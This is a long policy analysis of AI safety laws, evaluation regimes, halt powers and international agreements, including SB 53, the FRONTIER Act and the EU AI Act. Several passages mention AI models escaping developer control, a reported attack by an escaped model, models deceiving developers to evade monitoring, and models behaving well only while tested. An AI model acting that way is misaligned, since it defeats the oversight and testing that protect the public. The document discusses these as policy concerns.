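California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report on each new model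 and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. At the rate estimated earlier, Anthropic spends that much on computing in about 36 minutes.

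Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company writes the framework, so the cheapest way to avoid a fine is to promise little. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with a document that describes its practices only in general terms. The law can therefore hold a company to spending it has already promised, but gives it little reason to promise more.

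The law also misses some serious accidents. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face attack. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that campaigners want a lower threshold for this reason.

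New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar disclosure duties but allow only 72 hours to report incidents. Their fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Outside evaluation

Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors. Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble, because developers choose and pay them. The law requires "demonstrated competence" but gives no state agency explicit power to define it.

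California took the opposite approach in September 2026 by regulating evaluators before requiring anyone to use them. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approving independent verification organizations. These organizations can charge developers market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still want an audit, because a court can consider it as evidence if someone sues over harm from a model.

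AB 1405 covers auditors who check compliance with state law. It requires a public registry by January 2029 and bans unregistered auditors after that, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws, which would otherwise come very late for an industry that changes its models every few months.

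Evaluation can be expensive. Anthropic's contract with Accenture costs about $200 million a year, close to the lowest estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute. Fixing the problems that evaluators find should affect spending more than the evaluation itself, but only if someone can make the company fix them.

### Showing that the risk is acceptable

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

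A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, offers companies one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to define in advance how much risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that level. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and their precautions. The company still proposes its own criteria, but it has to justify them to a regulator that can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is enough to affect a safety budget, though the threat depends on the Commission's willingness to impose such fines.

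Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, a company's precautions would instead be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Act's strictest duties would apply to companies that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. These companies would have to hire a federally licensed evaluator to report at least every six months on whether their precautions are adequate.

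This test could allow far too little safety spending, because it checks only whether the model is better than no model, not whether more safety would be worth its cost. In the worked example, a model with expected benefits of $200 billion would pass once the developer had spent $16 billion and cut the chance of disaster to 2%. A model with benefits of $500 billion would pass after $7 billion, which the developer would have spent anyway. Another $1 billion would still reduce the world's expected loss by about $50 billion, but the test would not require it.

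The bill also has an enforcement gap. It would fine a company up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an evaluator or respond to the evaluator's report, but it lists no fine for precautions the evaluator finds inadequate. Bullock made a similar complaint about an earlier draft. The Commerce Department could narrow the gap by writing strict minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

### Power to halt a model

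Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bill would give the decision to a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
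| Size of the threatened harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the company immediately and last up to 45 days. The company could get a hearing at the department, but it could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

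thezvi argues that the government must be able to halt a dangerous model first and argue about it later. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that courts can act quickly in emergencies and that such a large power needs protection against abuse. The company has recent experience of this, because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

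Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so requiring one need not be slow. Commerce would have more difficulty getting evidence, since thezvi notes that its only information from inside the company might come from an evaluator the company had chosen. An immediate order followed by a court hearing within days would probably be better than either bill, because a company can recover from a mistaken halt of a few days, but the damage from a model that should have been stopped may be irreversible.

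thezvi also objects that an incident like the Hugging Face attack would not reach the draft's thresholds. That is partly right. The thresholds apply to the harm a model could foreseeably do, not only to the harm it has done, so a cheap first attack could still justify a halt. But Commerce would have to convince a judge that the next attack could be vastly worse. Cimino said that Anthropic took the thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He added that the draft would require companies to report a model that breaks out and reaches outside systems, so the attack would at least have been reported.

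The threat of a halt could change budgets more than any fine, because a company that took it seriously would spend a good deal to avoid one. If a 45-day order idled a quarter of Anthropic's chips, it would waste about $450 million of computing, roughly the middle estimate of what the company spends on safety compute in a year.

### California's November recommendations

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but the recommendations he released on 18 November 2026 include both. Four outside experts advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers discussed earlier. Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens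 Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Companies would have to prove that they met the standards. If a company could not, a court could forbid further development until it did, explains Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Companies would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The deadline for reporting most incidents would fall from 15 days to two.

Two of the recommendations would affect budgets directly. The first would require companies to report every quarter how they divided their compute, and the state could cap the share that went to AI systems doing AI research. The cap is closer to Larsen and Dean's than to a safety standard, and companies could try to evade it by relabelling that research. The second would fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts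 an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would pay a larger surcharge for a thorough audit than for a superficial one, so a charge on total compute would be a better way to raise the money.

None of this was law by 5 December, but the legislature may take it up in its new session, along with Senator Becker's bill. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised stricter rules. But Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdowns, and left out the cap on AI research.

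An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency law would take effect on signing but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both, but they could lose only a few votes. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

### Compared with a spending floor

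The main advantage of a safety standard over a spending floor is that a company can't pass a safety test by relabeling a project as safety work. The company can still train its models for the tests it expects or look for a lenient evaluator. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, which would remove much of that pressure.

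The main weakness of a standard is that some dangers have no reliable test. Testers can ask a model to help with a biological weapon and judge its answers. It is much harder to find out whether a model would deceive its developer if it had a good chance of succeeding, because a model that recognises the test can behave well until the test is over.

Even an honest test result can't rule out rare failures. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its research agents, and a failure rate of 0.3% would have meant more than three million failures. A tester would need about three billion trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that failures are rarer than one in a billion.

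When there is no good test of a model's safety, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous before halting it, so without a test the company could usually continue. California's recommendations would make the company prove compliance, which would give it a strong reason to pay for better tests. But if a state demanded proof that nobody could provide, its safety standard would become a ban on development, and people who would welcome a ban should argue for it openly.

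A floor or levy could complement a standard by funding research on dangers that evaluators can't yet measure.

### Should federal law override state law?

Bullock gives good reasons for federal rules. Federal agencies have far more experience than states in writing and enforcing technical regulations, and AI raises national security questions that states cannot handle. For example, a federal agency could set minimum standards for auditors, whereas Illinois has only a vague requirement.

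Companies also complain about following different rules in each state. This argument is weak so far because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are very similar. It would become stronger if California adopted its November recommendations and other states chose different rules.

Opponents of a federal override fear that Congress would replace state rules with weaker ones and then leave those unchanged for years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to CSIS. Wiblin thinks Congress is now unlikely to override California and sees lawsuits as the larger danger. Companies could argue that the state was restricting speech, regulating beyond its borders or ordering shutdowns without due process.

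The FRONTIER Act's override of state law is narrower than earlier ones but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. California could probably still order shutdowns, but it would lose the evaluators and reports it would use to judge when one was needed.

Anthropic's position has shifted under criticism. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, but its draft would override some state laws. Cimino replied to the criticism by saying the company would revise the draft to make clear that states keep an important role in regulating evaluators and shutdowns. He also warned that some members of Congress won't support a bill that places no limits on states. thezvi called the reply an improvement but still unacceptable, because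 the draft was not the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had said should come first.

A federal override of state law is worth accepting if the federal rules are stronger than the ones they replace. The FRONTIER Act is probably stronger than SB 53, since it would require outside evaluation and reports of any loss of control within 72 hours. But it would not be stronger than California's recommendations if those became law. A federal minimum that states could exceed would leave stronger state rules in place, if Congress would pass one.

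### Do company-backed rules protect the public or shut out rivals?

Like Amodei's industry pact, a law that a leading company supports can look like a way to burden its rivals. It could also lead to regulatory capture, in which regulators serve the industry they are supposed to control.

The thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act spare smaller companies the most expensive duties, so it is hard to argue that the rules burden large developers' rivals. Large developers have also fought strict rules. Several of the biggest opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and thezvi reports that Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections to oppose regulation before withdrawing $25 million of it.

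A shutdown requirement could still favour some companies over others. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded, while Anthropic and OpenAI run their strongest models on computers they control. A law requiring every developer to be able to shut down all copies of its models would effectively ban the most capable open models. That might be justified for models that could cause a catastrophe, but legislators should not let closed developers decide which models are that dangerous.

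Regulatory capture could also produce rules that are too weak. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice became law. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 before they passed, in New York after fierce opposition. A law that requires what leading companies already do adds little to their safety spending, though it may raise their rivals' costs.

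Anthropic's draft is more open to the second criticism than to the first. It would let companies pay their evaluators, require a judge's approval for a halt and override some state laws. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Cimino defends the draft as an opening proposal and says Anthropic is still working on stricter reporting, ways to stop companies shopping for lenient evaluators, and policies for slowing the whole industry. The draft makes one real concession by allowing a court to halt a model that a company is using only internally. Anthropic would have had little reason to offer the government that power over its own research if it merely wanted to burden its rivals.

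## The case for international bodies

A national safety law applies only within one country, but the harm it is meant to prevent may cross borders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of custom DNA. AI makes it easier to design a dangerous pathogen, but someone still has to turn the design into physical material, usually by ordering it from a synthesis company. The United States could require its own companies to screen every order. But China has about 34% of the world's providers, and a customer rejected by American companies could order from a country with weaker rules.

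Software travels more easily than DNA. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days in July before the company noticed. The Hugging Face attack disproves US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's claim that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but the United States and China each have reason to worry about how carefully the other builds its models.

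Safety research is also a global public good, so every country has some reason to let others pay for it. These are good arguments for some kind of cooperation. Supporters of international bodies often add that a country acting alone would lose AI development to others, but that claim is harder to establish.

### Would development move abroad?

A strict law could cost a country its lead if companies left, or if they stayed and foreign rivals overtook them.

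A frontier developer would find it difficult to move abroad to escape a safety law because it needs advanced chips. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). All countries outside the United States and China together have less than a seventh of America's capacity. A developer could build new data centres abroad, but the US government controls exports of advanced chips. In November it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reported. The rule is aimed at China, but a government could use similar controls against a company trying to avoid regulation.

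Laws can also apply to companies based elsewhere, as the EU's rules do to any developer that offers its models in the EU. Moving abroad would therefore mainly help a company avoid rules about what it does internally, such as a cap on capabilities research.

Foreign rivals are the bigger concern. President Trump said in September that America led China by at least a year and perhaps 18 months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best public American ones in early December. The full gap is probably wider, because American developers have stronger models they have not released. Still, America would lose a lead of that size if it halted for a year while China carried on at full speed.

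If the leading developers slowed down, China might not be able to carry on at full speed. Developers that are behind learn from the leaders' publications and sometimes train on the leaders' outputs (distillation), so they would have less to copy. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, says each lab has a "slowdown button that slows down all the other labs". Nobody knows how strong this effect would be between countries.

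Raising safety spending would put much less of the American lead in AI at risk than halting development would. If American developers devoted a third of the country's AI compute to safety, the remainder would still be 50% of the world's total, more than three times China's share. The comparison is rough, because these shares include chips that serve customers, but it suggests that the United States could adopt a demanding spending floor or safety standard and keep its lead without waiting for other countries. The fear of losing development to other countries is a much better reason to want an international agreement before a long pause than before a spending floor.

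### Four designs

International proposals differ in how much they would take out of national hands.

| Design | What the international body would decide | What governments and companies would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research fund | Which projects to pay for | Companies' own safety budgets; usually each country's contribution |
| Minimum standards | What every national regulator must require | How to enforce the rules and how much to spend on meeting them |
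| Inspection agency | Whether countries and developers are following agreed rules | The rules, and usually the punishment for breaking them |
| Treaty limiting development | How capable AI may become, or how fast | Safety budgets within the limit |

The best-known proposal for joint research funding comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Venice in September 2024, scientists including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton called for several Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. In the full statement, which Gardels reproduces, the money would come from states, philanthropists and companies. The organisers' own summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), mentions only governments and philanthropists. Leaving companies out would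 make the funds more independent, but it would also excuse the organisations with the most money from contributing.

The funds would pay for research on making AI safe and on verification, or ways to check what developers and other states say about their systems. The statement does not specify how states, philanthropists and companies would share the cost of reaching its target, a third of AI research and development. That division would be hard to negotiate. If countries contributed to a $3 billion annual fund in proportion to their compute, the United States would pay $2.25 billion and China $450 million. If they contributed in proportion to the size of their economies, the American share would fall to roughly a quarter, or $750 million.

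A fund would be much easier to check than a spending floor, because it would only require confirming that the money had arrived. But like a national levy, it would not give outside researchers access to unreleased models.

The UK AI Security Institute runs a small fund of this kind, the Alignment Project, which gives grants for alignment research in several countries. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and partners that included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, or about $36 million. That is about a sixth of the lowest estimate of Anthropic's yearly spending on safety compute. On the middle estimate used earlier, a fund would need about $2.4 billion a year to reach the Venice target for Anthropic's research compute alone.

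The Venice statement also proposes an international body that would bring national safety authorities together and make sure each adopted a minimum set of measures, including registering models and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger action. Developers would have to show their national authority that a system would not cross agreed red lines, such as copying itself without permission or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Countries could deny market access to those that did not comply.

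Trager and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling specialised chips to that country. A developer would deal only with its own country's regulator, which would have to be strict enough for the country to keep its certificate.

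This arrangement suits governments that don't want foreign officials inside their companies. But the import ban may be too severe to be credible. So many businesses now use AI that a ban could cover most of a country's exports, and its trading partners might prefer to overlook a weak regulator. Cutting off the country's supply of chips would be a more limited penalty.

In 2023, OpenAI proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) describes how similar inspections might work for AI. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to prove how they produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

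Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 1% of a country's chips. If inspectors examine 300 chips chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was used in the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The sample size needed is about the same whether the country has one million chips or ten million. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so the register of chips matters more than the number of inspections.

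Shavit's method is also designed to check training. An agency that wanted to limit how much research AI agents do would have to check how companies run finished models, which is harder because the chips running those agents can serve customers an hour later.

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a detailed draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

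Such a treaty would set the pace of development without requiring anyone to spend more on safety. It would also need regular revision as training methods improved. If they became four times as efficient, a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what had previously taken 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that governments are not yet willing to sign.

### What AI companies' staff and Amodei want from governments

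The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. It does not ask for a treaty or for the slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. As with an industry pact, any slowdown would have to be collective and verifiable, the Center for AI Safety explains.

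The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It probably won support partly because it asked for little. A government could meet the request without committing to slow anything down, by paying for verification research, which is also half of what the Venice funds are for.

Amodei's September essay proposes that governments go further by requiring every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators and by giving legal support to the industry pact described earlier. Finally, it proposes that the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

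TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei calling that last step, a global agreement on pace, "unlikely". In the meantime, he wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they have room to slow down. He would protect that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing the theft or unauthorised distillation of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

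These two aims conflict. A bigger lead makes it safer for America to slow down alone, but it gives China less reason to sign an agreement that would preserve the gap. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries. Such a threat might get China to negotiate, but it could also convince Beijing that it needs to catch up first.

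### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. Officials have described more agreement than the two governments have put in writing.

| Meeting | In the governments' written statements | In officials' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November; a channel for AI incidents | Trump: the United States will not be "putting on brakes" |
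| Shenzhen, November | No agreement on military AI | Bessent: humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Trump: the two countries will adopt "joint guardrails" |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the September commitments from a White House fact sheet, which calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry listed the same dialogue and channel in a separate statement, according to Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue; operationalise boards of trade, investment*. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

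The November understanding is less certain. Bessent described it in a television interview the day after the meeting, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. In a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That is consistent with Bessent's version but does not confirm it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

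Trump also told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be the part of the talks most relevant to safety budgets, since a shared test could become a shared standard. So far, the two countries have announced no agreement on how much to spend on safety or how fast to develop AI.

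The incident channel could still help. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese company, the Chinese government might think the US government was responsible. A quick explanation through the channel would take almost no effort and could prevent retaliation.

### Other international bodies

The other existing bodies have wider membership but no power over developers. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024 to compare testing methods and run joint tests. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China.

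In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where every member state can discuss it. The General Assembly planned the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can set a binding standard or make anyone pay for safety research.

Meanwhile, China and the United States have been building their own groups. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and it soon grew to 37, mostly from the Global South. The American-led Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing AI supply chains, has 26 signatories. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* compares them to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both new groups. Countries with ties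 to both could help connect the groups' safety standards, though neither group was set up mainly for that purpose.

### Would an agreement come in time, and would it hold?

International agreements usually take years. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, began in 1957, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963. In September 2026, Amodei estimated that the swarm of AI agents he fears might be only 6 to 12 months away.

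Smaller agreements can be reached faster. News of the planned US–China dialogue broke on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026), and the two governments announced the incident channel about nine weeks later. ChinaTalk suggests that DNA screening could come next, because it is narrow, fairly easy to verify and costs AI developers little. Governments can also pass their own laws first and make them compatible later. Transformer predicts something like this, with each country limiting dangerous models for its own reasons until the two sets of limits become a bilateral agreement.

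The United States and China together hold about 90% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier development without the consent of nearly 200 governments. But nobody else could force either of them to comply, so the agreement would depend on each side's threat to leave it or cut off trade. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI* argues that AI can't be bargained over like tariffs, because both countries think it determines their relative power. That is a strong objection to a treaty that would lock in the gap between them, but a much weaker one to joint safety research or incident reports, which can help both countries without changing who is ahead.

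Even willing partners would need to check that the others were keeping their promises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that, according to Anthropic, a meaningful pause would require several developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Some promises are much easier to check than others. An inspector can confirm a payment to a fund, or place a fake order for a dangerous DNA sequence and see whether the company ships it. Counting chips is harder, particularly if smugglers are moving them.

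An international minimum for spending on AI safety would be very hard to verify. Auditors already struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research in their own countries, and under a treaty they would have to do it inside a rival country's most secret laboratories. Governments that want to decide jointly how much to spend on safety would do better to pay into a common fund than to promise that each of their companies will spend a certain share.

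### Who would have a say?

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out most of the people AI could harm. Poorer countries have little compute to bargain with, and might have to follow standards written for companies they do not host. The Korea Times suggests that "middle powers" pool their resources to gain more influence. That would help countries with some money and computing capacity, but not the poorest.

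A joint fund could give poorer countries a say in how safety money is spent. Its rules could give them half the seats on its board even if they contributed very little, as the Montreal Protocol's fund for protecting the ozone layer does. They could then direct some of the money to their own researchers, or to dangers that matter less to rich countries. Large contributors might give less if they had less control, so the founders would have to accept some loss of funding to gain legitimacy. Even if the fund included many countries, limits on AI development could start with the two that have most of the compute.

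Rich countries worry about losing control too. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. An inspection agency or a treaty would restrict what governments could do, and an international body able to stop AI development would hold a great deal of power that voters could not remove. Common standards enforced by national regulators would take away much less control, because each country would keep its own laws and courts. A fund would require governments to give up almost nothing except money.

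A country that refused all of these arrangements would not control the danger either. The United States can regulate OpenAI, but it can't make a Chinese developer test a model before releasing it. To influence that decision, the United States has to offer something in return, and China is likely to ask for some say over American models.

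## Have companies kept the promises they made to governments?

Since 2023, AI developers have made four main sets of safety promises to governments. Most of the leading developers have produced the documents they promised, and some have let governments test their models before release. But none of the promises included a specific sum of money or share of compute, and there is no good evidence that they led any company to spend more on safety.

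| Promise | What it said about companies' resources | Who checks | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Invest in protecting model weights; advance safety research | No official body | Companies showed evidence for about half of what they promised |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Nothing | Government institutes, if companies let them in | Governments tested some models before release |
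| Seoul, May 2024 | Keep investing in risk management and give it enough resources | No official body | 11 of 20 companies published a safety framework around the deadline |
| White House, September 2026 | Nothing | An auditor that each company hires | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed the first set of promises in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

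The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) asks companies to "invest" in only one kind of safety work, protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. It also commits them to advancing safety research, but sets no amount. A company with five safety researchers could claim to have kept that promise by hiring a sixth or by keeping the five it had.

The promises about particular models also had a narrow scope. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any company had yet released, so a developer could have launched a slightly weaker model without testing it. The version for the September signatories covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, and the text included no provision for anyone to check compliance in the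 meantime.

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check, in August 2025. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They answered each question for all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

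The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies whose models didn't produce audio or images got the points automatically. The eight companies whose models did produce them averaged 84%, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

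The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it is inconsistent about Palantir, a data analytics company. It lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero but gives it full marks in a table. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing to show that they protected their weights.

These scores measure public evidence, so they can understate or overstate what companies did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security could score zero because it published nothing, and it might have a good reason not to, since describing its defences could help an attacker. The security scores are therefore probably too low. Other scores may be too high, because companies earned points for untested claims and kept those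 points even if they did something contradictory elsewhere. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study contains even less information about spending. Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for advancing safety research. Nvidia earned it with a free toolkit for building safer chatbots, and OpenAI with its safety framework, a policy document. A company with a thousand safety researchers would have earned the same point. The question closest to budgets was whether a company gave its trust and safety team enough resources and authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, by giving their teams a role in product launches and the power to block misuse, and neither had to publish a budget.

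The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the best scores reflect what those companies would have done without signing.

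Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future promises. Each promise should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Governments should fit promises to each company's business, since securing model weights made little sense as a request to companies that hardly develop models. The public should be able to check the results, for example through a report from each company six months after signing.

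### Government testing after the Bletchley summit

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there signed a declaration that called for more transparency from developers, better safety tests and more public-sector expertise. Several of them also reached an understanding with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that governments should help test the most advanced models before and after release.

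The understanding was not legally binding. It did not specify how early a government would get a model, how much of the system its testers could examine, or what would happen if they found a serious danger. Governments also bore most of the cost of this testing, since taxpayers paid for the testers and a company had to provide only access and some staff time.

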